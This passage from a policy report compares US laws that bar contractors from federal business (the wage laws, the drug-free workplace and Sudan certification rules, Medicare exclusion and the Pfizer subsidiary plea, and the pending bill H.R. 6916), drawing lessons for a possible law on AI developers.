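Another lawyer's account, Abrahams Wolf-Rodda's *Service Contract Act Violations*, seems to contradict this. It says that in practice unusual circumstances "are not all that unusual" for contractors that cooperate, because investigators have considerable discretion over what to recommend. Both lawyers are probably right, but about different stages of a case. An employer has a good chance of avoiding debarment while it is still dealing with the investigator, but a poor one after a judge has ruled against it. The judge cannot shorten the three-year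 term, so even a sympathetic employer is either spared debarment or barred for the full three years.

The two acts compare as follows.

| | Davis-Bacon Act | Service Contract Act |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Construction above $2,000 | Services above $2,500 |
| Trigger | Disregard of obligations to employees or subcontractors | Any violation of the act |
| Who has to prove what | The department must prove disregard | Once there is a violation, the employer must prove unusual circumstances |
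| Exception in the statute | None | Recommendation by the Secretary of Labor |
| Length | Three years | Three years |
| Other firms covered | Any firm in which a listed person has an interest | Any firm in which a listed person has a substantial interest |

The row on proof matters most for anyone drafting a similar law. Both acts can spare an employer who made an honest mistake. Davis-Bacon makes the employer's state of mind part of what triggers the bar, while the Service Contract Act considers it only in deciding whether an exception applies. If the evidence about state of mind is unclear, the employer should therefore avoid the bar under Davis-Bacon but not under the Service Contract Act.

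### How often exclusion follows a violation

From fiscal year 2014 through 2019, the Wage and Hour Division completed 5,261 Service Contract Act cases and found violations in 3,562 of them. GAO counted 60 debarments over the same period, about 10 a year, or 1.7 percent of the cases with violations.

The division rarely debarred even employers that seemed to have little claim to leniency. In at least 379 of the cases, it recorded that the employer had earlier violations of this act or another labor law, and only 19 of those cases ended in debarment. Since the department's own test for leniency requires a good compliance history, one would expect far more debarments. Some of the earlier violations may have been minor, though. Investigators also did not have to record earlier violations, so the true number of repeat violators could be higher. In 223 cases, some of which may be among the 379,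 the employer refused to comply with the division's findings. That is almost four times the total number of debarments. But in 10 of the 45 refusal cases whose files GAO read, the employer had already gone bankrupt or closed.

Most violators remained eligible for federal contracts. During the period, 622 contractors with violations received 11,398 further federal awards worth more than $35 billion. Postal Service contractors accounted for half of the 60 debarments but only 16 percent of the cases, so the risk of debarment was very uneven.

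The most recent yearly figures available are from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which obtained them from the Labor Department:

| Debarments | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Bacon Act | 9 | 10 |
| Service Contract Act | 8 | 7 |

These totals are close even though the Service Contract Act makes exclusion the default and Davis-Bacon requires proof of disregard. The two acts' debarment rates can't be compared without matching counts of Davis-Bacon violations. But if the wording of the debarment standard mostly determined the outcome, the Service Contract Act should produce many more debarments than it does.

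More recent figures cover money instead of debarments. The department collected more than $14.1 million in Davis-Bacon back wages in fiscal year 2024, down from over $17 million the year before, according to HR Dive. The electricians' union claims a much steeper fall since then. IBEW's *Trump Administration’s Labor Law Enforcement All but Disappeared in 2025* puts Davis-Bacon "penalties" at about $1.3 million in 2025, against an average of $21 million a year under President Biden. The union has an interest in strict enforcement, and its figures may not measure the same thing as HR Dive's. Across all the laws it enforces, the division still recovered more than $259 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Labor's *$259 Million+ recovered for 176,957 workers*, but Davis-Bacon is small enough that a collapse in its recoveries would not be visible in that total.

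The wording of the Service Contract Act helps explain why a mandatory exclusion is so rare. The 90-day duty to forward a name begins when a hearing examiner finds a violation. If the employer pays the back wages and the department never asks for a hearing, there is no such finding and the deadline never starts. The act also refers to firms that "a Federal agency or the Secretary has found" in violation, so an investigator's finding is arguably enough, but the department does not work that way. Officials at the start of the process choose which cases go to a judge, for whom exclusion is close to mandatory.

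Those officials gave GAO several reasons for not seeking debarment against employers with earlier violations, including limited resources, the length of the process and the availability of other tools. None of these is an unusual circumstance under the department's regulation, which concerns the employer's conduct. The data don't show how many employers avoided debarment because they met the unusual circumstances test rather than because the department lacked time to pursue them.

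The Labor Department also has a reason to avoid debarment even when it has the staff. Its main aim is to get workers their money and keep them employed, and debarring a company that depends on federal contracts may put it out of business. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center considers the department's restraint understandable for this reason, though it also calls statutory debarment for labor violations a "relatively weak" protection for the Defense Department. The environmental bars avoid this conflict at the point of exclusion, because a conviction excludes the company whether or not the EPA wants it excluded.

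Officials told GAO that the threat of debarment is still useful because contractors who want to avoid it agree to pay back wages and give assurances about the future. The recovery figures are consistent with this. Employers complied with the division's findings in 94 percent of cases with violations and paid about $220 million of the $224 million they had agreed to pay. But employers also had other reasons to pay, such as the risk that an agency would withhold their contract payments. The division does not routinely compare the results of debarment, compliance agreements and its other tools, so it can't show how much of the money employers paid because of the threat.

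## The Drug-Free Workplace Act and Sudan Act punish broken promises to the government

The Drug-Free Workplace Act of 1988 and the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007 both require contractors to give the government an assurance to win a contract. Under the Drug-Free Workplace Act, a contractor agrees to take certain steps against drugs at work and can lose its eligibility for up to five years if it does not. Under the Sudan Act, a contractor certifies that it does no business in certain Sudanese industries, and the government can bar it for up to three years if the certification is false.

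Neither act requires officials to bar a company, so they have more freedom than under the pollution and wage laws. But the two acts are the closest precedents for a law that relies on companies' own declarations, such as a safety certification by AI developers.

### What contractors agree to do about drugs

The Drug-Free Workplace Act applies to contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, the value below which agencies can use shorter buying procedures. A company that will not agree to provide a drug-free workplace cannot win such a contract. The current text of 41 U.S.C. 8102, which PolicyRisk's *Drug-free Workplace Requirements for Federal Contractors* (2026) reproduces, defines a drug-free workplace through seven duties. The company must:

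- publish a statement that prohibits illegal drugs in its workplace and says what will happen to employees who break the rule;
- run an awareness program on the dangers of drugs, the company's policy, the counseling available and the penalties;
- give a copy of the statement to every employee who will work on the contract;
- tell those employees that they must obey the statement and report any conviction for a drug crime in the workplace within five days;
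- report such a conviction to the contracting agency within 10 days of learning of it;
- discipline convicted employees or send them to a treatment program;
- make a good-faith effort to keep the workplace drug-free by doing all of the above.

A separate section of the U.S. Code (2018) gives the company 30 days after an employee reports a conviction to discipline the employee or require treatment. Individual contractors need only agree not to make, distribute, possess or use illegal drugs while performing the contract.

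Most of these duties are paperwork, and none requires drug tests. A company could carry out all seven even if some of its employees use drugs, and a company that never hands out the statement violates the act even if none of its employees do.

Until 1994, the act covered contracts of $25,000 or more, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Drug-free workplace requirements for Federal contractors* (2009). Congress then raised the threshold and exempted purchases of commercial items. A company that sells ordinary office software to federal departments therefore makes no promise about drugs on those contracts, however much they are worth.

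### Violated duties and convicted employees

An agency can exclude a contractor that "is violating, or has violated" any of the first six duties. Because past violations count, an agency can still exclude a contractor that publishes its drug policy late.

The agency can also exclude a contractor if the number of its employees convicted of workplace drug crimes indicates that it did not make a good-faith effort to keep its workplace drug-free. An agency can enforce the good-faith duty against a contractor only through such convictions, but it can also act directly on a grant recipient's failure to make a good-faith effort.

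The act sets no minimum number or percentage of convictions. Five convictions would suggest little about a shipyard with 10,000 workers but a good deal about a guard company with 20. The crimes must have occurred in the workplace, and arrests do not count.

The agency will often depend on the contractor for this evidence. Employees report their convictions to the company, and the company reports them to the agency, so a company that reports faithfully helps build the case against itself. A company that hides convictions violates the act, but the agency may never find out. Any law that counts a company's self-reported incidents against it has this problem.

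### From suspended payments to debarment

The sanctions start with the contract that the company already holds. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Suspension of payments, termination of contract, and debarment and suspension actions* (2026) sets out three steps:

1. If the contracting officer finds in writing that there is adequate evidence to suspect a violation, the officer may suspend payments under the contract.
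2. If the officer finds in writing that a violation occurred, the officer may terminate the contract for default.
3. An officer who starts either action must refer the case to the agency's debarring official, who may suspend the company from new contracts or debar it.

Other exclusions usually block new contracts but leave existing ones running. Here, a company that relies on monthly invoice payments to pay its workers could be in serious financial trouble well before the government decides whether to debar it.

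The Drug-Free Workplace Act requires a contracting officer who finds cause for a sanction to start an "appropriate action," but it does not require the agency to impose the sanction. The head of the contracting agency decides, whereas the EPA and the Labor Department control exclusion under the pollution and wage laws. The contracting agency can easily check whether a contractor has published a policy, but it also needs the contractor's work, so it has a reason to accept a late correction.

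*Subpart 9.4* repeats both grounds among its own causes for suspension and debarment. The Congressional Research Service found only one other explicit overlap, for false "Made in America" labels. The act also sends these cases through the regulation's procedures, so a contractor can presumably argue that it is presently responsible, as in any discretionary debarment.

The main difference is the five-year maximum. In theory, neglecting a drug awareness program could get a company barred for longer than contract fraud usually does, though an official would find it hard to defend five years for a missing notice.

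### A waiver that the 2015 survey missed

The Congressional Research Service's survey lists no waiver for the Drug-Free Workplace Act, but 41 U.S.C. 8105, a separate section of the same chapter, contains one. The waiver dates from the original 1988 act and was still in the official edition of the U.S. Code in February 2026. The survey's count of 13 statutes without a waiver is therefore at least one too high.

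Under section 8105, the head of an agency may waive any of the sanctions for a particular contract if they would "severely disrupt the operation of the agency" and harm the government or the public. The agency head cannot delegate this power. In an ordinary debarment, a designee can also approve dealings with the company, and the reasons only have to be "compelling." To waive a sanction on a grant, the agency head only has to find that the sanction would not be in the public interest.

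### Whether agencies use the power

It is unclear how often, if ever, agencies have debarred contractors under the Drug-Free Workplace Act. Sections 8102 and 8105 do not require agencies to report debarments, and the Congressional Research Service's table describes the power to debar but does not show how often agencies have used it.

The act's design gives some reasons to expect few cases. The duties cost little, and commercial purchases are exempt. An agency that discovers a missing policy can usually get the contractor to publish one, if necessary by withholding a payment. To prove a lack of good faith from convictions, the agency has to learn of several convictions for crimes in one company's workplace. These reasons are plausible, but only figures from the agencies could confirm them.

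### The Sudan certification

Congress passed the Sudan Act in December 2007 in response to the mass killing of civilians in Darfur. The act mainly supported state governments that wanted to sell their investments in companies operating in Sudan. Section 6 of U.S. Congress' *Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007* (2007) also requires each federal contract to include a clause in which the contractor certifies that it does not conduct certain business operations in Sudan.

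The certification covers only power production, mineral extraction, oil and military equipment, so a company that only sold soft drinks in Khartoum could certify truthfully. Its exceptions include work under a Treasury Department license, aid to peacekeepers or humanitarian groups, and operations the company has voluntarily suspended.

Under the wording in the Federal Register (2008), a company certifies "by submission of its offer," so it repeats the statement with every bid and does not have to sign a separate form. The act contains no exemption for commercial products.

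If the head of an agency determines that a company's certification under the Sudan Act was false, the agency may terminate the contract and suspend or debar the company. The act limits debarment to a maximum of three years, though the Congressional Research Service lists the term simply as three years. The *Remedies* section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets the same maximum and requires agencies to follow the procedures in subpart 9.4. The act does not require proof that the company knew its certification was false, though the official deciding the case would probably count an honest mistake in the company's favor.

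The President may waive the certification requirement case by case if this is in the national interest. A waiver lets a company with restricted operations in Sudan win a contract without lying. It does not end the debarment of a company that has already lied, which may be why the 2015 survey lists no waiver.

### Few contractors to catch, and no reliable list

GAO's *Sudan Divestment* (2010) checked whether agencies were following the Sudan Act. It searched for federal contracts awarded to the 88 companies on a widely used list of firms with business ties to Sudan, covering June 2008, when the rules took effect, to March 2010. Only one company had received any, and those contracts were of a type that did not require the certification. GAO found no violation, and no agency had asked for a waiver.

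The certification may have had little to prevent, despite this apparently complete success, because the companies on such lists were foreign and some may never have wanted American government contracts. GAO's search covered only the period from the day the rules took effect, so it cannot show whether any of the companies had sold to the government before. The act also permits agencies to buy from subsidiaries and affiliates of companies with ties to Sudan, and agencies kept doing so. A corporate group could therefore drill for oil in Sudan through one company and sell to the Pentagon through another.

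An agency would also have had trouble proving that a certification was false. GAO compared three lists of companies operating in Sudan and found they differed significantly. Securities law did not specifically require companies to disclose such operations, and GAO recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission consider requiring them to. Without reliable public information, a contracting officer would have had to investigate a foreign company's oil or mining business, which few are equipped to do.

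### Whether the Sudan Act is still in force

The contracting rule still appears to be in force. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Scope of subpart* (2026), in the edition effective March 13, 2026, lists the Sudan Act among the laws it implements. The regulation also still contains the certification, in *Prohibition on Conducting Restricted Business Operations in Sudan* (2009). Individual agencies may be using different wording because the regulation is being rewritten.

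Section 6 ends 30 days after the President certifies to Congress that Sudan has met five commitments, including an end to attacks on civilians and free access for humanitarian aid. The first Trump administration certified progress on some of these points, but the White House made its *Certification Pursuant to Section 6(e) of the Comprehensive Peace in Sudan Act* under a different law, so that certification does not end the contracting rule.

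The Sudan Democratic Transition, Accountability, and Fiscal Transparency Act of 2020 later amended and repealed some provisions in the part of the U.S. Code where the Sudan Act appears. The regulation still uses the certification, which suggests that section 6 was not repealed, but does not prove it.

### False statements and broken promises

The two acts now compare as follows.

| | Drug-Free Workplace Act | Sudan Act |
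|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Agreement to carry out seven duties | Certification of no restricted business in Sudan |
| Trigger | A violated duty, or a telling number of workplace drug convictions | A false certification |
| Maximum length | Five years | Three years |
| Commercial purchases | Exempt | Not exempt under the act |
| Waiver | By the agency head, to prevent severe disruption | By the President, for the certification requirement only |

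Until 1996, the Drug-Free Workplace Act also used certification. A contractor certified that it would provide a drug-free workplace, and an agency could debar it for certifying falsely or for failing to do what it had certified. Congress then replaced "has certified to the contracting agency that it will" with "agrees to" and removed false certification as a ground for debarment.

The government probably lost little from the change. A promise about the future is false when made only if the company never intended to keep it, and intentions are much harder to prove than a failure to publish a policy. The Sudan certification, by contrast, concerns the company's present business, so it is true or false on the day of the bid.

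This also limits what the Sudan Act can punish. Suppose a mining company bids in March, truthfully certifies that it has no operations in Sudan, and opens a gold mine there in June. The company hasn't lied, so the act gives no ground for debarring it, although it can't truthfully bid for another contract. By contrast, a contractor that drops its drug awareness program in June has broken its agreement and can be debarred. If the mining company had lied in March and left Sudan in April, it could still be debarred for the lie.

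The Sudan Act has the clear advantage of rewarding both honesty and quick correction. A company that openly drills for oil in Sudan cannot give the certification, so it normally cannot win the contract, but it faces no debarment and can bid again as soon as it suspends its operations. A company that hides its operations there risks debarment for up to three years. Under the Drug-Free Workplace Act, a contractor that admits a violation gives the agency the same ground for exclusion as one that conceals it, though the official may choose to take its honesty into account.

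If a certification is precise, the agency can also punish a company for certifying falsely without judging how harmful the underlying conduct was. A company either operates an oil well in Sudan or it doesn't. But if a company certifies that its safeguards are "adequate," the agency has to establish what "adequate" means before it can call the statement false.

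## Health care and drug-approval law show how firms respond to mandatory exclusion

A company convicted of defrauding Medicare cannot be paid by any federal health program for at least five years. A drug maker or hospital chain that depends on those programs might not survive exclusion. In the best-known case, the 2009 Pfizer settlement, prosecutors kept Pfizer eligible by taking a guilty plea from a subsidiary with little business of its own.

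This bar applies to payments for health care, and a related law bars companies from applying to sell generic drugs. Although neither law is mainly about federal contracts, health care is a better example of how large companies and prosecutors respond to mandatory exclusion than pollution or wage law, because a pollution conviction bars only one facility and the wage laws don't require a conviction.

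### Mandatory and permissive grounds

The U.S. Code's *Exclusion of certain individuals and entities from participation in Medicare* (42 U.S.C. 1320a-7) requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to exclude people and companies after four kinds of conviction. It also lets the Secretary exclude them on a longer list of other grounds, a power lawyers call permissive exclusion. The department's Office of Inspector General (HHS-OIG) has long made these decisions for the Secretary.

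The table shows the four mandatory grounds in the current U.S. Code and some of the permissive ones, with minimum periods from a 2009 edition of HHS-OIG's *Exclusion Authorities*.

| Ground | Type | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for a crime related to a federal health program | Mandatory | Five years |
| Conviction for patient abuse | Mandatory | Five years |
| Felony conviction for health care fraud | Mandatory | Five years |
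| Felony conviction involving controlled substances | Mandatory | Five years |
| Misdemeanor conviction involving controlled substances | Permissive | Three years |
| Excessive charges, or unnecessary or substandard care | Permissive | One year |
| Loss of a professional license | Permissive | As long as the state's own penalty |
| Fraud, kickbacks and similar conduct | Permissive | None |

The last ground gives HHS-OIG a lot of power over companies because, unlike the mandatory grounds, it does not require a conviction. In the terms used for the contracting statutes, exclusions on those grounds are mandatory but not automatic, since HHS-OIG still has to impose them.

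Federal health programs will not pay for anything that an excluded person or company provides, orders or prescribes. An employer that hires an excluded person risks civil penalties, so HHS-OIG tells health care employers to routinely check its public list of exclusions. Exclusion is much harsher than debarment under subpart 9.4, which usually lets existing contracts continue. An excluded drug maker would lose its Medicare and Medicaid sales of drugs already on the market.

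A mandatory exclusion lasts at least five years, and the regulations set no maximum, according to LeadingAge's *Secretary Kennedy Extends Exclusion Authority to CMS* (2026). HHS-OIG excluded a Texas rheumatologist for 50 years after he falsely diagnosed patients with chronic illnesses and billed for their treatment.

Anyone HHS-OIG excludes can appeal to an administrative law judge, then to the department's appeals board and finally to a federal court, according to its *Exclusions FAQ*. But the exclusion can take effect long before the appeal ends. In April 2026, in the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Musa Bangura, DAB CR6877* (2026), the judge upheld a five-year exclusion that had begun in May 2025. The judge could not have shortened it because five years was the statutory minimum. Under the Service Contract Act, by contrast, an employer can keep winning contracts while it fights its case.

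The waiver is narrow. An earlier version of the statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's amendment notes, let the Secretary waive a mandatory exclusion for program-related crimes if a state asked and the excluded party was a community's only physician or only source of an essential specialized service. Congress has since reworded this provision. The older wording fits a rural clinic much better than a national drug company, even one that is the only source of a patented medicine.

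### Mostly individuals

HHS-OIG excluded 2,548 individuals and companies in the 12 months to March 2026. It reported 1,336 of these exclusions in its *Fall 2025 SAR* (2025), a semiannual report to Congress, and the other 1,212 in its *Spring 2026 SAR* (2026). Only 58 of the 2,548, about 2 percent, were companies or other entities. The reports do not separate mandatory from permissive exclusions or give the sizes of the 58 entities.

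Exclusions totaled 2,839 in fiscal year 2025, including the 1,503 that WilmerHale's *HHS Office of Inspector General Issues First Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) gives for the first half of the year. The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes a steady decline in half-year exclusions over two years, from 1,795 to 1,212.

Companies' low share of exclusions does not by itself show that they escape exclusion, because the penalty also covers people who lose a license or abuse a patient, and those are mostly individual offenses. Still, HHS-OIG has excluded some executives for conduct fairly similar to Pfizer's. One ran two drug manufacturing companies and was excluded for at least 15 years after he was convicted of distributing an unapproved drug with misleading claims about its safety and effectiveness.

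Exclusion also fails to keep some providers out of federal health programs. A Maryland woman already excluded for Medicaid fraud secretly opened new behavioral health companies and billed Medicaid again, with her daughter managing the billing. Private insurers that run Medicare plans paid $72 million over three years for services associated with excluded providers or people convicted of certain felonies, according to the title of an October 2026 audit listed in HHS-OIG's *What's New* (2026).

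The number of exclusions may soon rise. On July 20, 2026, Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced plans to give exclusion authority to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two programs. Until then, only HHS-OIG had that authority, according to McDermott's *CMS enforcement arsenal expands to share OIG’s exclusion authority*. Holland & Knight (2026) report that industry observers expect more exclusion cases as a result. But CMS also has to keep medical care available to Medicare patients, so it might be more cautious with large suppliers than HHS-OIG has been.

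### Drug-approval debarment

Congress passed the Generic Drug Enforcement Act in 1992 after a corruption scandal at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the act, Congress found "substantial evidence that significant corruption occurred" in the FDA's approval of abbreviated drug applications, which companies use to seek permission to sell generic copies of existing drugs.

The act's debarment provision is 21 U.S.C. 335a, *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*. If a company is convicted of a federal felony over the development or approval of a generic drug application, the Secretary must debar it from submitting such applications or helping others submit them. Individuals face mandatory debarment too. Congress wanted to stop people convicted of crimes involving drug regulation from working for drug companies at all.

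Debarment is permissive for lesser offenses by companies, including federal misdemeanors, state felonies and conspiracies related to generic drug applications. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must also find that the type of conduct undermines the regulatory process, which mandatory debarment does not require.

The company debarment is much narrower than exclusion from Medicare. It bars the company from the process it corrupted, but does not by itself stop the company from selling drugs the FDA has already approved. It also would not have applied to Pfizer in 2009, because Pfizer's offense involved marketing a brand-name drug. A prosecutor probably has less reason to fear that a conviction would cut off patients' medicines, although a company that makes only generics could still lose its future business.

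It is unclear how often the FDA debars companies, as opposed to individuals, so the statute provides little evidence of how well a narrow mandatory bar works. It is still a useful example of how to write one.

### The Pfizer plea

In September 2009, the Justice Department announced that Pfizer and its subsidiary Pharmacia & Upjohn Company would pay $2.3 billion, then the largest health care fraud settlement in the department's history. The criminal part concerned Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug that Pfizer had withdrawn in 2005. Pfizer had promoted it for uses and dosages that the FDA had refused to approve because of safety concerns.

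The subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to the felony of misbranding Bextra with intent to defraud or mislead. The criminal penalties were a $1.195 billion fine and a $105 million forfeiture. Pfizer paid another $1 billion to settle civil claims about Bextra and three other drugs, including allegations that it had paid kickbacks to doctors and other health care providers.

The Justice Department's announcement does not mention exclusion or explain why prosecutors charged the subsidiary instead of Pfizer. That explanation comes from a 2010 CNN investigation, which other outlets have quoted or summarized. According to Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary*, CNN found that the subsidiary was four ownership levels below Pfizer and was created on the day in 2007 when Pfizer and prosecutors agreed on a guilty plea in an earlier case.

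The earlier case concerned kickbacks to a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that runs drug coverage for insurers. The prosecutor argued that Pharmacia had offered more than $12 million in inflated payments to get better treatment for its drugs. Drug Topics' *Pfizer to pay nearly $20 million in PBM kickback scheme* reports that the settlement would permanently exclude the subsidiary from all federal health programs. Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc. pleaded guilty, according to Pink Sheet's *Pharmacia Is First Manufacturer Busted For Receiving Kickbacks From A PBM*. Pfizer gave the same name for the company pleading guilty over Bextra.

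The Bextra conviction apparently excluded a Pfizer subsidiary that was already permanently excluded. CNN reported that the subsidiary had never sold "so much as a single pill," in a passage mindbrane quoted in *The Short Arm of the Law*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. Pfizer paid the fine, but the exclusion had almost no practical effect.

Prosecutors told CNN that excluding Pfizer would probably have caused it to collapse. They expected Medicare and Medicaid patients to lose access to its products, employees uninvolved in the fraud to lose their jobs, and shareholders to lose heavily. Lewis Morris, an official at the Department of Health and Human Services, said the government had to ask "are we harming our patients" by excluding a company, according to Life Extension Magazine, which reprints part of CNN's text.

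Techdirt doubted that Pfizer was too important to exclude and suggested that other companies would have taken over its products. That might have worked eventually, but a patient who needed a patented drug could not have waited for Pfizer to sell a patent or a factory. The government's concern about patients therefore seems reasonable, even if the prediction of collapse was exaggerated.

### Corporate integrity agreements

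Large health care companies usually negotiate a corporate integrity agreement with HHS-OIG instead of accepting exclusion. The company promises to carry out specified compliance measures, and HHS-OIG normally agrees in return not to use its permissive exclusion power over the conduct covered by the settlement. Companies negotiate similar administrative agreements in discretionary debarment.

Pfizer's agreement lasted five years and required annual reviews of its compliance program, according to FDAnews' *Pfizer to Pay $2.3 Billion, Undergo Annual Reviews for Off-Label Promotion* (2009). Senior executives and board members had to certify compliance every year, and Pfizer had to publish detailed disclosures on its website. Personal certifications are useful because they make it harder for executives to deny responsibility for compliance.

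HHS-OIG entered into 15 such agreements in 2025, slightly fewer than in previous years, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review*. Three other companies or organizations refused to sign one. HHS-OIG put them on its "heightened scrutiny" list, a public warning that it may monitor them more closely, but did not exclude them. Large companies continue to sign agreements. For example, HHS-OIG posted one with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics in November 2026.

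### Who really decides

When a conviction requires exclusion, the prosecutor and the defendant's lawyers in a large case effectively decide whether exclusion follows when they negotiate the outcome. They can agree that a subsidiary will plead guilty, choose an offense outside the four mandatory grounds, or resolve the case through a civil settlement, which produces no conviction.

The defendant has a strong incentive to push for one of these outcomes. A company can often survive a large fine, but it may expect exclusion to put it out of business and prefer to risk a trial. The prosecutor would then have to spend years on a case that might fail, and winning could harm patients. A guilty plea by a subsidiary gives the prosecutor a conviction and a large payment without either risk.

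The Pfizer case supports this explanation unusually well because prosecutors gave the consequences of exclusion as their reason. But it is one case, the account of the prosecutors' reasons comes from one news investigation, and Pfizer was exceptionally large. Prosecutors might have worried about jobs and shareholders even if exclusion had been discretionary. Measuring the effect of the mandatory rule would require comparing how prosecutors charged similar companies with and without it.

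The BP case suggests that the breadth of the bar matters. A subsidiary with substantial operations pleaded guilty even though exclusion was automatic. Because the bar covered only one facility, BP and the prosecutors had less reason to look for a shell company to plead guilty instead.

The wording of the health care statute also made the Pfizer arrangement possible. It requires the government to exclude the convicted "individuals and entities," and a parent company is legally a separate entity from its subsidiary. Congress could close that gap by extending exclusion to the parent or to any affiliate that took part in the crime. But the prosecutor could still choose a lesser charge or a civil settlement. If the government could not do without the parent's products, broader exclusion might lead to fewer convictions.

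A law on AI developers could have the same problem if federal agencies came to depend on one company's models. The problem would probably be less severe than in Pfizer's case if existing contracts could continue while the company was barred from new ones.

### What the threat still achieves

The main defense of mandatory exclusion is that a penalty can be useful even if the government seldom imposes it. Pfizer had a strong reason to accept a record fine and five years of oversight because it could have lost all its federal health business if the parent company had been convicted. Daniel Levinson, the inspector general at the time, said he expected the agreement to make drug marketing more honest.

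The threat of exclusion evidently did not stop Pfizer from breaking the law. Mike Loucks, the acting U.S. attorney in Massachusetts, noted that while Pfizer was negotiating a settlement over its newly acquired subsidiary Warner-Lambert, it "was itself in its other operations violating those very same laws." *Big Penalties for Big Pharma*, a commentary by the government watchdog group POGO, called penalties like Pfizer's "just another cost of doing business."

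Each settlement of this kind may also weaken the threat. A company that has seen prosecutors protect a major supplier from exclusion can reasonably expect similar treatment if it is just as hard to replace. A small clinic is easier to replace and can't expect the same. The threat is therefore most convincing against the companies and individuals whose exclusion would cause the government the least trouble.

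Pfizer's integrity agreement is better evidence for giving an official discretion over exclusion than for making exclusion mandatory. Mandatory exclusion gave Pfizer a reason to keep the parent company from being convicted, and probably increased the amount it was willing to pay. But once a company has a listed conviction, HHS-OIG cannot waive exclusion in return for better compliance. It can do so under its permissive power, which also covered the kickbacks alleged against Pfizer itself.

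## Bills to make exclusion automatic for fraud, foreign bribery and labor violations

In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6916, a bill that would bar people from federal contracts, grants and loans for three years if they are convicted of defrauding federal programs. The exclusion would be automatic, so a debarring official would not have to decide each case. Members of Congress have proposed similar rules for foreign bribery and for contractors that break labor laws.

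Supporters say agencies leave too many offenders eligible for contracts. Critics answer that automatic exclusion could deprive the government of suppliers it needs, and that companies would be less willing to report violations or settle cases if doing so guaranteed their exclusion. Both objections are weaker against H.R. 6916, which targets individuals, than against a bar on companies.

### How H.R. 6916 would work

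The idea came from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the joint body of the officials who investigate fraud and waste in federal agencies. In its legislative priorities, CIGIE (2019) argued that many people convicted of defrauding federal programs stay eligible for federal money, perhaps partly because of a lack of resources or information. A criminal court has already given these people due process, so an agency has little reason to examine the same conduct again. CIGIE cited narrower laws that already make exclusion automatic, including a limited five-year exclusion for individuals convicted of a felony arising out of a defense contract.

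A bill introduced in October 2024 was referred to a committee but went no further, according to Congress Docket's *Federal Program Integrity and Fraud Prevention Act of 2024*. Representatives Keith Self (R-Texas) and Emily Randall (D-Washington) introduced H.R. 6916 in December 2025.

Under the text that the House passed (Congressional Record, 2026), agencies could not award, renew or extend a contract with a convicted person for three years after the conviction, or give that person a grant or other financial assistance. The bill lists 24 sections of federal law that can trigger the bar, including those on false claims, theft of public money, wire fraud and money laundering. The crime must also arise out of a federal contract, grant, loan or other assistance. A contractor who defrauds only private customers would therefore stay eligible unless an agency debarred him through the ordinary process.

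The bill defines "convicted" broadly, including deferred prosecutions in which the defendant admitted guilt or responsibility. In a deferred prosecution, prosecutors hold back charges while the defendant meets certain conditions.

The Attorney General would have to notify the General Services Administration, which runs SAM, of each conviction, and the agency would then add the person to the exclusion list. The bill requires "timely" notice and a "prompt" update but sets no deadline for either. Because the three-year exclusion runs from the conviction, any delay shortens the time that contracting officers can see it. The period also does not pause while the person is in prison, so someone who serves four years could be eligible again on release. Randall told the House that the bar would last "at least 3 years," but the bill sets exactly three. An agency that wanted a longer exclusion would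 have to use discretionary debarment, which the bill leaves in place.

Under H.R. 6916, the head of an agency could waive the bar case by case on finding the waiver "justifiable," and would have to send Congress the reasons immediately. That standard is looser than the "compelling reason" an agency head needs to deal with a debarred company, or the "paramount interest" the pollution laws require. The bill therefore keeps a good deal of discretion, but it would make exclusion the default for convicted fraudsters, whom an official now has to act to exclude.

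### Convicted people and their companies

The bill would exclude individuals convicted of fraud and any entity of which such an individual is a beneficial owner, meaning someone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25 percent. A company convicted of fraud would not be excluded unless one of its beneficial owners had also been convicted. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia described the bill more broadly in the House debate, saying it would ban "individuals and companies convicted of defrauding the government."

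The omission of companies was deliberate, at least in the original proposal. CIGIE wrote in 2019 that the new power could be limited to individuals because agencies could still debar companies at their discretion.

The definition of beneficial owner also leaves out a person who acts solely as an employee and whose control comes only from the job. This exception arguably covers a chief executive with no stake in the company, so the company might stay eligible after the executive's conviction. Large public companies would face little risk of exclusion even without this exception, since they rarely have a 25 percent owner and can dismiss a convicted manager.

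The bill is more likely to affect small firms run by their owners, but it could miss even these because it requires the General Services Administration to list the convicted individual, not the individual's businesses. A contracting officer who searched SAM for the company's name might find nothing. The bill also contains no procedure for disputing a listing. A person might deny having substantial control of a company or say that the crime did not arise out of a federal award, and the criminal court may not have decided either point.

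### The evidence behind the bill

The sponsors told the House that more than 95 percent of the people convicted in 550 felony fraud cases involving pandemic programs had not been suspended or debarred. The figure comes from CIGIE, which attributes it to "our analysis" on its page of legislative priorities and says that the convictions covered three years. CIGIE does not say there which years it used, how it chose the cases or how many of them had been referred to a debarring official.

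Randall's account of the figure has changed. In her March statement to the committee, *House Oversight Committee Markup* (2026), Randall said the inspectors general found that "500 of 550" had escaped exclusion, which she also described as more than 95 percent. But 500 of 550 is about 91 percent, and more than 95 percent would be at least 523.

By either number, exclusion seldom followed conviction, and the bill is meant to change that. Neither number measures how many of these people later received federal money. Many pandemic fraudsters obtained loans or benefits and may never have wanted a federal contract. Self told the House about a repeat offender who submitted at least 22 fraudulent applications for pandemic loans and caused losses of more than $250,000, but he did not say that any of the applications came after a conviction. If they all came before a conviction, the bill would not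 have stopped them. The bill also applies only to people convicted after it becomes law, so it would not exclude anyone in CIGIE's analysis.

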